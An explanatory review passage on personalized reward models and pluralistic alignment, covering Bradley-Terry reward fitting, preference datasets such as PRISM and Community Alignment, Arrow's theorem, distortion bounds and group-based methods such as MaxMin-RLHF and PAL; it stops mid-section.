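# Personalized Reward Models and the Limits of Pluralistic Alignment

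## Reward models, individual preferences and the meanings of pluralism

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what comes next. Training on huge amounts of text makes it fluent. To make it a good assistant as well, developers adjust it with human feedback, usually through a second model called a reward model. The reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and it gives each answer a numerical score, the reward. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers with higher rewards.

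Most developers pool the preferences of everyone who gave feedback and fit a single reward model to them, called a global reward model. But people disagree about how long an answer should be, about religion, and about when a chatbot should refuse. A personalized reward model can score the same answer differently for different users or groups. Personalized reward models are part of pluralistic alignment, a wider effort to build AI systems that serve people with differing values.

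### From choices to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard way of turning a pile of such pairs into a score. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in reward:

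P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model gives a formal answer a reward of 2.0 and a casual answer a reward of 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will pick the formal answer about 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap. A reward therefore has no meaning on its own and can't be read as a mark out of ten.

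Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the formal answer and 1.31 if they picked the casual one, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. After enough pairs, the model can score answers that nobody has rated. The usual test is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100%. If people choose one answer over the other exactly 73% of the time for some kind of pair, even a perfect reward model will miss 27% of those choices.

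A personalized reward model takes the user as an additional input when it scores an answer. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as r(x, y, u), for prompt x, answer y and user u. The Bradley–Terry formula does not change. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), for example, a pretrained model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that can differ from user to user.

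The example of the formal and casual answers comes from Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. One user prefers the formal answer and the other prefers the casual one. A global reward model fitted to both users learns a gap near zero between the two answers' rewards, which suits neither user. A personalized reward model can learn a gap of +1 for the first user and −1 for the second, and so predict that they choose the formal answer 73% and 27% of the time, but it has to learn each user's gap from far fewer choices.

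### From a score to an answer

A reward model writes nothing itself, so developers need some way of making the policy act on its scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would drag the policy far away from the fluent model it started as. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

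average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, original policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread their probability over answers, and β sets how strongly the reward affects the new policy. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original policy writes a formal and a casual answer equally often, and the formal answer's reward is higher by 1. The new policy writes the formal answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. A large β therefore turns a mild preference into a near-certain choice and, as Halpern and colleagues point out, amplifies a small error in the reward in the same way.

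Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose among answers without changing the policy. The policy generates N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The method is simple, but it can only select from the answers the policy generated.

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward earlier, while the policy is still choosing tokens. *COPE*, the method in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025), compares a generic model with a copy tuned to one user. If the generic model gives a candidate token a 10% chance and the tuned copy gives it 30%, the token gets a high implicit reward, and COPE picks the candidate with the highest reward. The method therefore needs no separate reward model, though other reward-guided decoding methods use one during generation.

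Storage and computation weigh heavily in the choice of how to personalize a model. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists the options: train a whole policy for each user, keep only a small set of user-specific components, or keep one shared policy and use the personalized reward to guide decoding or pick among N candidates. Guided decoding and picking among candidates spare the developer from storing millions of policies, but they add computation to every answer because the scoring has to happen while the user waits.

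### Three kinds of pluralism

These methods do not settle what a pluralistic system should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible aims, which call for quite different answers to a contested question such as whether the law should allow assisted dying.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would set out the case from personal autonomy, the case from the sanctity of life, the worry about pressure on old and disabled people, and the compromise of allowing it only in terminal illness. Everyone who asks gets roughly the same survey. The difficulty is deciding how wide the window should be, because if it is too wide, the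 model presents a fringe view as equal to the others.

A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect the values of a chosen person or group. For example, it should produce an argument against assisted dying when asked to answer from within Catholic teaching, and an argument in favour when asked to answer as a liberal who puts autonomy first. Somebody has to decide which perspectives the model can be steered toward, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels reduce people to stereotypes. Many Catholics disagree with their church on assisted dying.

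A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a population does. If 60% of a country favours legal assisted dying, 30% opposes it and 10% is undecided, then across a hundred fresh conversations about sixty of the model's answers should be in favour, thirty against and ten undecided. This is useful for simulating a survey but rather odd for a person seeking advice, since the view they get depends on chance, and the model expresses a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it.

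Personalized reward models steer answers toward each user's preferences, which is a form of steerable pluralism where the "group" is one person. They fit that definition imperfectly, because Sorensen and colleagues ask that an answer follow from the chosen values, whereas a reward model learns which answers someone picked. A person who values honesty may still pick the flattering answer, and the reward model will learn that choice. Steerable and Overton pluralism can also overlap, because a user may want to see all sides of every question, and steering faithfully to that preference would produce an Overton answer.

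### Where information about a user enters

Take a user who keeps choosing short answers. A developer could act on that in three places.

A developer can personalize a language model through its reward model. If a user has tended to choose short answers, the reward model scores short answers higher for that user, and this affects the policy only through reinforcement learning, best-of-N sampling or guided decoding. Another method, context personalization, changes the text the policy reads before answering. The system adds a line such as "prefers short answers", a profile, or memories of old conversations, but the reward used to train the policy is the same for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that this method is cheap to deploy because it requires no change to any model's parameters, but that long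 histories must be compressed into a summary that loses information, and that prompts change surface behaviour more easily than reasoning. Lastly, a developer can build a separate model for each audience, such as a country or profession, and give everyone in that audience the same model.

Some reward models also take a persona, a short description of the user, as input, so the same sentence about a user can go to more than one of these places. It matters which model receives the sentence and whether the reward changes.

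A personalized reward model can rank ready-made answers well and still be a poor guide for a policy, because optimizing the policy for high scores leads it to answers unlike any in the training pairs. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that a reward model with desirable properties need not produce a policy that has them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by accuracy and by how well policies do under best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, then checks whether the two rankings agree.

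Drawing conclusions about personalized rewards from studies of personalized context is just as risky. Suppose a study finds that a chatbot agrees with its users more once it has their profiles. No reward changed in that study, so the fault lies in how the policy uses a profile. A personalized reward might make things worse if the user tends to choose agreeable answers, or better if the user has a record of choosing corrections, and the study cannot show which. This matters in practice because much of the evidence on the risks of personalization comes from profiles and memories in the context. A test of a separate model for, say, Brazilian users has a different limit, because it measures how well the model serves Brazilians on average and not how well it serves a Brazilian who disagrees with most of the others.

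### Style, values and facts

What people disagree about matters as much as where a system stores the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The team then read samples of the disagreements and labelled their causes by hand, often finding more than one for a pair.

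Style was the most common source of disagreement. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and formatting played a part in 20% and 32% respectively. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Other disagreements were about values. When asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one model replied that there are none and another offered some. In 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, at least one answer contained an error or was otherwise broken, which some annotators may have missed or forgiven.

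A reward model treats every preference as a choice of A over B, but these choices call for different treatment depending on the reasons behind them. Giving short answers to someone who likes them harms nobody. Giving someone political answers that match their politics is more delicate. And if a user picked an answer because they missed the mistake in it, personalizing to that choice trains the reward model to reward the mistake. Gârbacea argues that style, tone and format are fit to personalize, value-laden topics need safeguards such as user control, and factual accuracy must stay the same for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between facts and values, calling an answer "correct" if it can be verified conclusively or nearly everyone across backgrounds would agree with it, and "reasonable" if the evidence is only suggestive or large parts of the population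 accept it.

Preferences about tone can be hard to separate from preferences about content. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that annotators in one dataset favoured answers that frame things optimistically and leave out criticism. When someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, this apparent preference about tone determines whether they hear about the risks.

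### PRISM and Community Alignment

Many preference datasets throw away the record of who chose what, which makes them useless for personalization. Two large public ones keep it.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey covering their demographics, their values, their instructions for an ideal AI, and how much qualities such as factuality or creativity mattered to them. The survey was followed by six conversations, two on any topic, two on something important to the participant, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model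 then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. Some participants stopped after the survey, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed opening-turn ratings from 1,396 people.

Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is newer and larger. Paid annotators in five countries chose the best of four answers, both to set prompts and to prompts of their own, over two to four turns. (The same paper reports a survey of 15,000 people, which is a separate study and not part of the dataset.)

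| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 surveyed, 1,396 of whom rated answers | 3,603 |
| Where from | Born in 75 countries; largest samples from the US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Judgement | Score for each answer | Choice of one answer in four |

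A "comparison" in the table means one prompt with its set of answers, and it can yield several preference pairs. If a person chooses one answer out of four, that gives three pairs, because the chosen answer is preferred to each of the others. If the person instead gives all four answers different scores, that gives six pairs, because every answer can be ranked against every other.

The datasets also differ in where the answers came from, which limits what a reward model can learn from them. If every answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, a user's choice among them can't show that they wanted a religious one. PRISM's opening answers were sampled independently from many models, with instructions to keep to 50 words or fewer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote each set of answers together, under an instruction to represent diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that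 PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values. So a reward model fitted to PRISM may learn little about a user's values, even from value-laden conversations. Even in Community Alignment, individuals differed most on a stylistic feature, whether answers used paragraphs or bulleted lists.

So few choices per person may not be enough, and Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from per-user terms on either dataset. Both datasets provide evidence only about reward models. PRISM participants judged models that had not adapted to them, and Community Alignment prompted its model for diverse values without mentioning the annotator. Other experiments are needed to test how people respond to an assistant that already has their profile in its context.

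## Why one reward model cannot represent users who disagree

The case for personalized reward models rests on four claims: people want different answers; pooling their choices into one reward loses information about who wants what, and how strongly; that loss leaves people worse served; and a model that adapts to its users can recover some of what is lost. A reader can accept the earlier claims and reject the last. Nearly all the evidence is mathematical or comes from simulations. It concerns how reward models and policies learn from preference pairs, and none of it tests context personalization.

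### Two groups, two answers

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. For 60% of users, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 4. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, a user in the larger group picks A 88% of the time and a user in the smaller group picks it 2% of the time. The pooled choices favour A by about 54% to 46%. A global reward model fitted to them scores A 0.14 higher than B, and a policy trained hard on that score gives A to nearly everyone.

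| | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Everyone gets B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Each user gets the answer they prefer | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

B is the better single answer, so giving everyone A loses 0.4. A developer who knew how much people cared could avoid that loss and still give everyone the same answer. Giving everyone B loses a further 1.2 compared with giving each user their favourite, and only personalization can recover that.

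The global reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order because users' choices only weakly reflect how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Raising the reward gap from 2 to 4 increases the chance that a user picks the preferred answer only from 88% to 98%, so the smaller group's stronger preference has little effect on how often each answer is chosen.

More data of the same kind would not help, because choices would also split 54–46 in a population where everybody is nearly indifferent, with a gap of 0.14 in favour of A. In that population, A is the better answer for everyone and personalization gains nothing. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that if the data do not record who made each choice, no algorithm can reliably rank answers by their average reward across different types of user.

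Asking the same person twice separates the two populations. If the two choices are independent, people repeat their first choice 86% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of user types. This is a good reason to keep annotator identities in a dataset, even when each person makes few choices.

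Comparing A for everyone with B for everyone requires a common scale of value, which is a strong assumption. A Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish someone who chooses decisively about trivial things from someone with a lot at stake. The gain from personalization doesn't depend on a common scale, because giving each group its preferred answer leaves nobody worse off than giving everyone A or everyone B.

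### A mixed population is not an average user

One might still hope that a global reward model describes a typical user, if not any real one. But a mixture of Bradley–Terry users is generally not a Bradley–Terry user. An example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of user and three answers:

| Answer | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
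| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This population picks X over Z 86% of the time, or odds of about 6 to 1, and Y over Z 63% of the time, or about 1.7 to 1. For a single Bradley–Terry user, those two rates would determine how often the user picks X over Y. The odds would be 6 divided by 1.7, roughly 3.5 to 1, so the user would pick X 78% of the time. The actual population splits almost exactly in half between X and Y, so no three rewards can reproduce all three choice rates, however much data the developer collects.

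Training still produces the rewards that fit the data least badly. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score, these rewards rank answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. With only X and Y in the dataset, Y wins narrowly, in line with the averages. Adding Z, which is nobody's favourite, puts X on top because X beats Z more often than Y does. So the ranking of X and Y depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

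Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys and treated the response options as competing answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions, about one in five, and the top option for 136. They simulated the comparisons from survey responses, so the results are weak evidence of how often chatbot training goes wrong.

Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, as Halpern and colleagues note, but it doesn't reliably protect a minority. Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer a joke to a plain answer, valuing them at 1 and 0.5, while the other 10% find the joke offensive and value it at −10. The plain answer has the higher average value, but users choose the joke 56% of the time.

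The same problem affects direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats the change in an answer's probability relative to the original policy as an implied reward, and assumes that a single Bradley–Terry user made all the choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that this implied reward also ranks answers by Borda count.

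Shirali and colleagues offer a partial repair and an exact one. If the data link just two choices by the same person, a developer can estimate how much users differ and correct DPO part of the way toward the average reward. The exact repair needs a choice from every user type on every pair, and it learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. For example, suppose the groups that prefer A and B are equal in size. If one user is drawn from each group, both will pick A 1.6% of the time and both will pick B 11.7% of the time. The ratio of those figures is e^−2, and −2 is the sum of the two groups' reward gaps, +2 and −4, so unanimous choices reveal the total reward. The method discards the other 87% of cases, in which the two users disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, any direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard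 the disagreements.

Their more practical suggestion is to train a personalized reward model for each type of user, average the scores and relabel the data with the average. Personalized reward models could therefore be useful even to a developer who wants one answer for everyone. The average is also the natural target for a shared policy, because adding a constant to all of one user's rewards changes neither that user's predicted choices nor which response has the highest average. It can change who appears worst off, which is a problem for methods such as MaxMin-RLHF that train for the worst-off group.

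Pooling modestly reduced accuracy in an experiment by Shirali and colleagues. They relabelled a public dataset of chatbot answers with the choices of three simulated user types, who liked long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled choices agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous choices. For policies trained directly on the choices, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

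### What Arrow's theorem adds

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, often comes up in this debate. It concerns voting rules that combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into one shared ranking, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Arrow wanted a rule that works for any set of individual rankings, places A above B whenever everyone does, and orders A and B using only people's preferences between those two. He proved that only a dictatorship satisfies these conditions. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies this result to human feedback and concludes that a voting rule with all these properties would let one person make every decision.

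The theorem shows that any method of merging rankings must violate at least one of its conditions. Borda count violates the condition that the order of two options should depend only on preferences between those two, which is how Z could change the order of X and Y. Reward models can also fail the easier condition of unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less, because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons.

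The loss in the 60/40 example comes from ignoring how much people care, which rankings don't record. Arrow's theorem doesn't explain this loss, because the example has only two answers, and majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are two options. If a developer knew everyone's rewards on a common scale, averaging them would keep Y above X whether or not Z was available, and nobody would be a dictator.

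Arrow's theorem also does not measure how much harm a bad compromise does, or show that personalization is the remedy. Users who each get their own answer don't need a shared ranking, but a company still needs one for any rule that applies to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on what weakening Arrow's conditions makes possible, so the theorem is a poor reason to give up on shared decisions.

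Shirali and colleagues use Arrow's theorem in one of their proofs that anonymous choices cannot reveal the average reward. An algorithm that could recover the ranking by average reward could do so one pair at a time, and would therefore satisfy Arrow's condition that irrelevant options not affect the ranking. A stronger version of the theorem implies that such an algorithm must nearly always follow a single person's preferences, which the average reward does not do. Their other proofs reach the same conclusion without Arrow's theorem.

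Mishra also cites Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own affairs. The conflict arises when people care about what others get. The 60/40 example assumes they don't. If the larger group objects to anyone receiving B, the average value of 2.8 is too high.

### How much can a single policy lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss. A training method's distortion is the average value of the best single policy divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always matches the best single policy, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average value that policy would give them. In the 60/40 example, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 1.6 / 1.2, or 1.33.

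Their bounds assume that every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with rewards equal to η times those values. The number η is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each user makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

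This is 1.08 when η is 1, 2.07 when η is 4, and 5.0 when η is 10. Reliable choosers make the problem worse because someone who always picks their favourite reveals the order of their preferences but not the strength of those preferences.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison comes out 50–50. Let η be 4, and suppose 17% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 83% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer's average value is 0.17, about twice the others' 0.083, but nobody could find it from the data except by luck. When users make two or more comparisons each, a clever method might find it from patterns within each person's choices. The bound still holds for standard methods, which never favour an answer that loses to all the others.

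The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses one reward model for all users. Without a limit on how far the policy may drift from the original, RLHF's distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with η. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. This can happen when nearly all the training comparisons involve an answer that the original policy almost never writes. The drift limit keeps that answer rare, so the policy has to choose between two other answers, even though comparisons between them had little effect on the fitted reward.

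Nash learning from human feedback does better. It drops the reward score and looks for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion exactly matches the lower bound, with or without a limit on drift.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential result for RLHF to a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the original policy writes. If the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to η, which is as good as any method can do up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that differences between users do not usually make RLHF break down.

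That weakens the case against RLHF more than the case for personalization, because distortion compares a policy with the best single policy for everyone. Even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 would give the 60/40 population an average of 1.6 when 2.8 was possible.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A policy that does well on average can still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the bound to many groups at once. The developer lists the groups in advance, such as people over 60 and people with children, and knows which ones each user belongs to. With enough data, the paper's method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), achieves the distortion given by the formula above in every group simultaneously, with each group's distortion measured against the best single policy for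 that group.

This is difficult because groups overlap. A parent over 60 belongs to both the parents' group and the over-60 group but can receive only one answer. Training separately for every combination of memberships would work in principle, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, each with only a small part of the data. GLHF keeps a set of answer probabilities and a weight for each group. It blends the probabilities of all the groups a user belongs to, and each comparison updates all of those groups.

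GLHF learns answer probabilities from comparisons without fitting a reward, so it is neither a personalized reward model nor context personalization. It still supports the claim that knowing who is asking can help. If the groups in the 60/40 example were visible, the ratio for the whole population could fall to 1.6 / 2.8, or 0.57, because a policy that adapts to each group can beat the best single policy. The benefit depends on choosing informative groups. If membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the original bound. A group's distortion can approach 1 when nearly everyone in it shares a favourite answer.

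The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding a group increases it little. But serving a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons overall as serving one that makes up 10%. The requirement also depends on the number of candidate answers. With six answers, it is proportional to 5 if the system chooses which pairs to ask about and to 15 if it picks pairs at random.

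Each comparison requires an update for every group the user belongs to. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training, so the developer has to store them all. With a million comparisons, 20 groups and six answers, that comes to about 120 million numbers for a single prompt. The theory also covers only one prompt with a fixed list of answers, whereas a chatbot keeps getting new questions.

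Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person in training. Distortion in the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. However, serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement over Nash learning could have been achieved without using any preference data. GLHF had a clearer advantage in a second test, in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random answers 1.74. Two of the six answers were wrong, which helps explain why random answers did so badly.

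### When disagreement is not a difference in preference

All these results assume that a choice reveals a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often doesn't. The paper draws on decades of survey research showing that people who have no opinion will often supply one when asked. In a 1964 study by Philip Converse, for example, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers on several issues.

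Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. A good deal of apparent disagreement may therefore come from people with no settled view, and a personalized reward model fitted to such a person would be learning noise. The result doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right.

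Other choices reflect a real reaction to the situation at the time. People respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. Someone may want short answers at work and long ones at home. A reward model with one fixed set of preferences per user would pool that person's situations, repeating on a smaller scale the mistake of pooling users who disagree. Asking the same question twice in the same way won't reveal these differences, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also varying the wording and the order of the answers.

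Annotators may also be answering different questions. One may read "helpful" as informative while another reads it as emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent, so asking them the same question again won't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions before personalizing anything. That seems right for paid annotators, whose reading of an instruction may have little to do with what they want from a chatbot. None of the theorems can establish whether real datasets contain enough stable individual differences to be worth modelling, which is an empirical question.

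Finally, people may disagree because some of them are mistaken, though mistakes are not always easy to distinguish from differences in taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example from MultiPref in which the prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer is a flat no, the other treats the question as open, and two annotators chose differently. They may have different tastes in how confident an answer should sound, or different beliefs about sentience, but their recorded choices look the same either way.

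In other cases, one answer is false. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy for everyone may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual preference. Suppose answer B in the 60/40 example is a comforting falsehood about a medicine. The smaller group's value of 4 then measures how much they like hearing it, and the average of 2.8 includes misinforming them as a benefit.

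## Mixtures of reward models and inferred user types

Fitting a separate reward model to every user would require far more choices than most people ever make. Developers can reduce the number needed from each user by assuming that users belong to a few types, each with its own reward. The system infers the types and their members from users' choices, and learns each type's reward from its members' pooled choices. The experiments on these methods test reward models, or policies trained on their scores, but not context personalization.

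### What a shared reward costs each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a proof that a single reward must fail some groups. In the earlier 60/40 example, the pooled rate of choosing answer A is about 34 points from the larger group's rate and 52 points from the smaller group's. With two groups, each group's distance from the pooled rate equals the difference between the two groups' rates multiplied by the other group's share of users.

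The theorem turns this distance into lost reward. A group's alignment gap is the reward it loses, by its own standards, when it gets the shared policy and not one trained for it alone:

alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − s)

Here, s is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C collects constants from the training setup. The factor 1 − s is 0.9 for a group with 10% of users and 0.1 for a group with 90%. If there are more than two groups, the bound covers a group only if it is the one farthest from some other group.

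Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward, but it applies equally to a single policy. When two groups want different policies, any policy they share is less than ideal for at least one of them, no matter how many rewards the developer used to train it.

In a simulation with two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the larger group and fell to 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

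### Sorting users into groups

MaxMin-RLHF infers both the groups of users and a reward model for each group. Either would be easy to find if the other were known, so it starts with rough guesses and alternates between the two, using a version of a standard statistical procedure called expectation–maximization. It assigns each user to the reward model that makes that user's choices most probable, then retrains each model on the choices of the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but no group labels.

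Suppose one reward model predicts that users pick the shorter answer 80% of the time and another predicts 20%. A user picks the shorter answer in three of four choices. The probability of that record is 0.8³ × 0.2, or 0.102, under the first model and 0.2³ × 0.8, or 0.0064, under the second. The record is 16 times as likely under the first model, so the user joins the short-answer group. A user whose record fits one model only slightly better still counts as a full member of that model's group. Mistakes are more common with short records. After one choice, 20% of the people who like long answers would land in the wrong group, and after five about 6% would.

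In the test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the procedure sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated the users from written descriptions of two contrasting tastes, and the algorithm was given the number of groups in advance.

Real people are harder to sort into types. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) split 21 paid annotators into two groups based on their choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did barely better than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the groups were real. The split itself doesn't show that they were, because an algorithm set to find two groups will return two in any population.

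### Raising the reward of the worst-served group

Having found the groups, MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everybody. It looks for the policy that maximizes

(lowest average reward of any group) − (1/β) × KL(new policy, original policy)

In each round of training, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise the lowest average, so the group it targets can change from round to round.

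Adding a compromise answer C to the 60/40 example shows how this differs from maximizing the average:

| | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Value to the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Everyone gets B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Everyone gets C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Leaving aside the drift penalty, a policy that maximizes average value gives everyone B, and the larger group gets nothing. MaxMin-RLHF gives everyone C, which lowers the average value by 0.1. It ignores group size, so it would still pick C if the larger group grew to 99% of users or shrank to 1%.

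The choice of C also depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which can't be inferred from people's choices. If 3 were added to all of the larger group's rewards, the lowest reward would be 0 under A, 3 under B and 1.5 under C, so MaxMin-RLHF would choose B instead. A developer therefore has to set a common zero point before determining which group is worst served.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested policies on 50 prompts. GPT-4 judged how often each policy beat the original model according to each group's preferences. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy won 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A policy trained on a single reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times larger. The equal-size comparison is fairer because the MaxMin groups came from an even mix of users. With 50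 prompts, each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so only the second group's gain is large enough to take seriously.

A developer who wants to maximize average reward may not need to identify groups of users. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep a single reward model but train it only to predict which option in each pair the majority prefers, ignoring the size of the majority. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average reward if users' departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who leans one way, someone else leans equally far the other way. In a simulated population, the method reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12% of pairs to 8%. The 60/40 example breaks the symmetry condition, and the method would wrongly pick A, the majority's choice.

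### PAL: users as blends of prototypes

MaxMin-RLHF uses its groups only during training, so a new user gets the same policy as everyone else. PAL (short for pluralistic alignment; Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each user their own reward. It represents a user as a blend of K prototypes, with nonnegative weights w₁ to w_K that sum to one, rather than assigning them to exactly one type.

The method comes in two versions. In PAL-A, each prototype is a point, and the user's ideal point a is the weighted average of those points. The reward is higher the closer an answer comes to the ideal:

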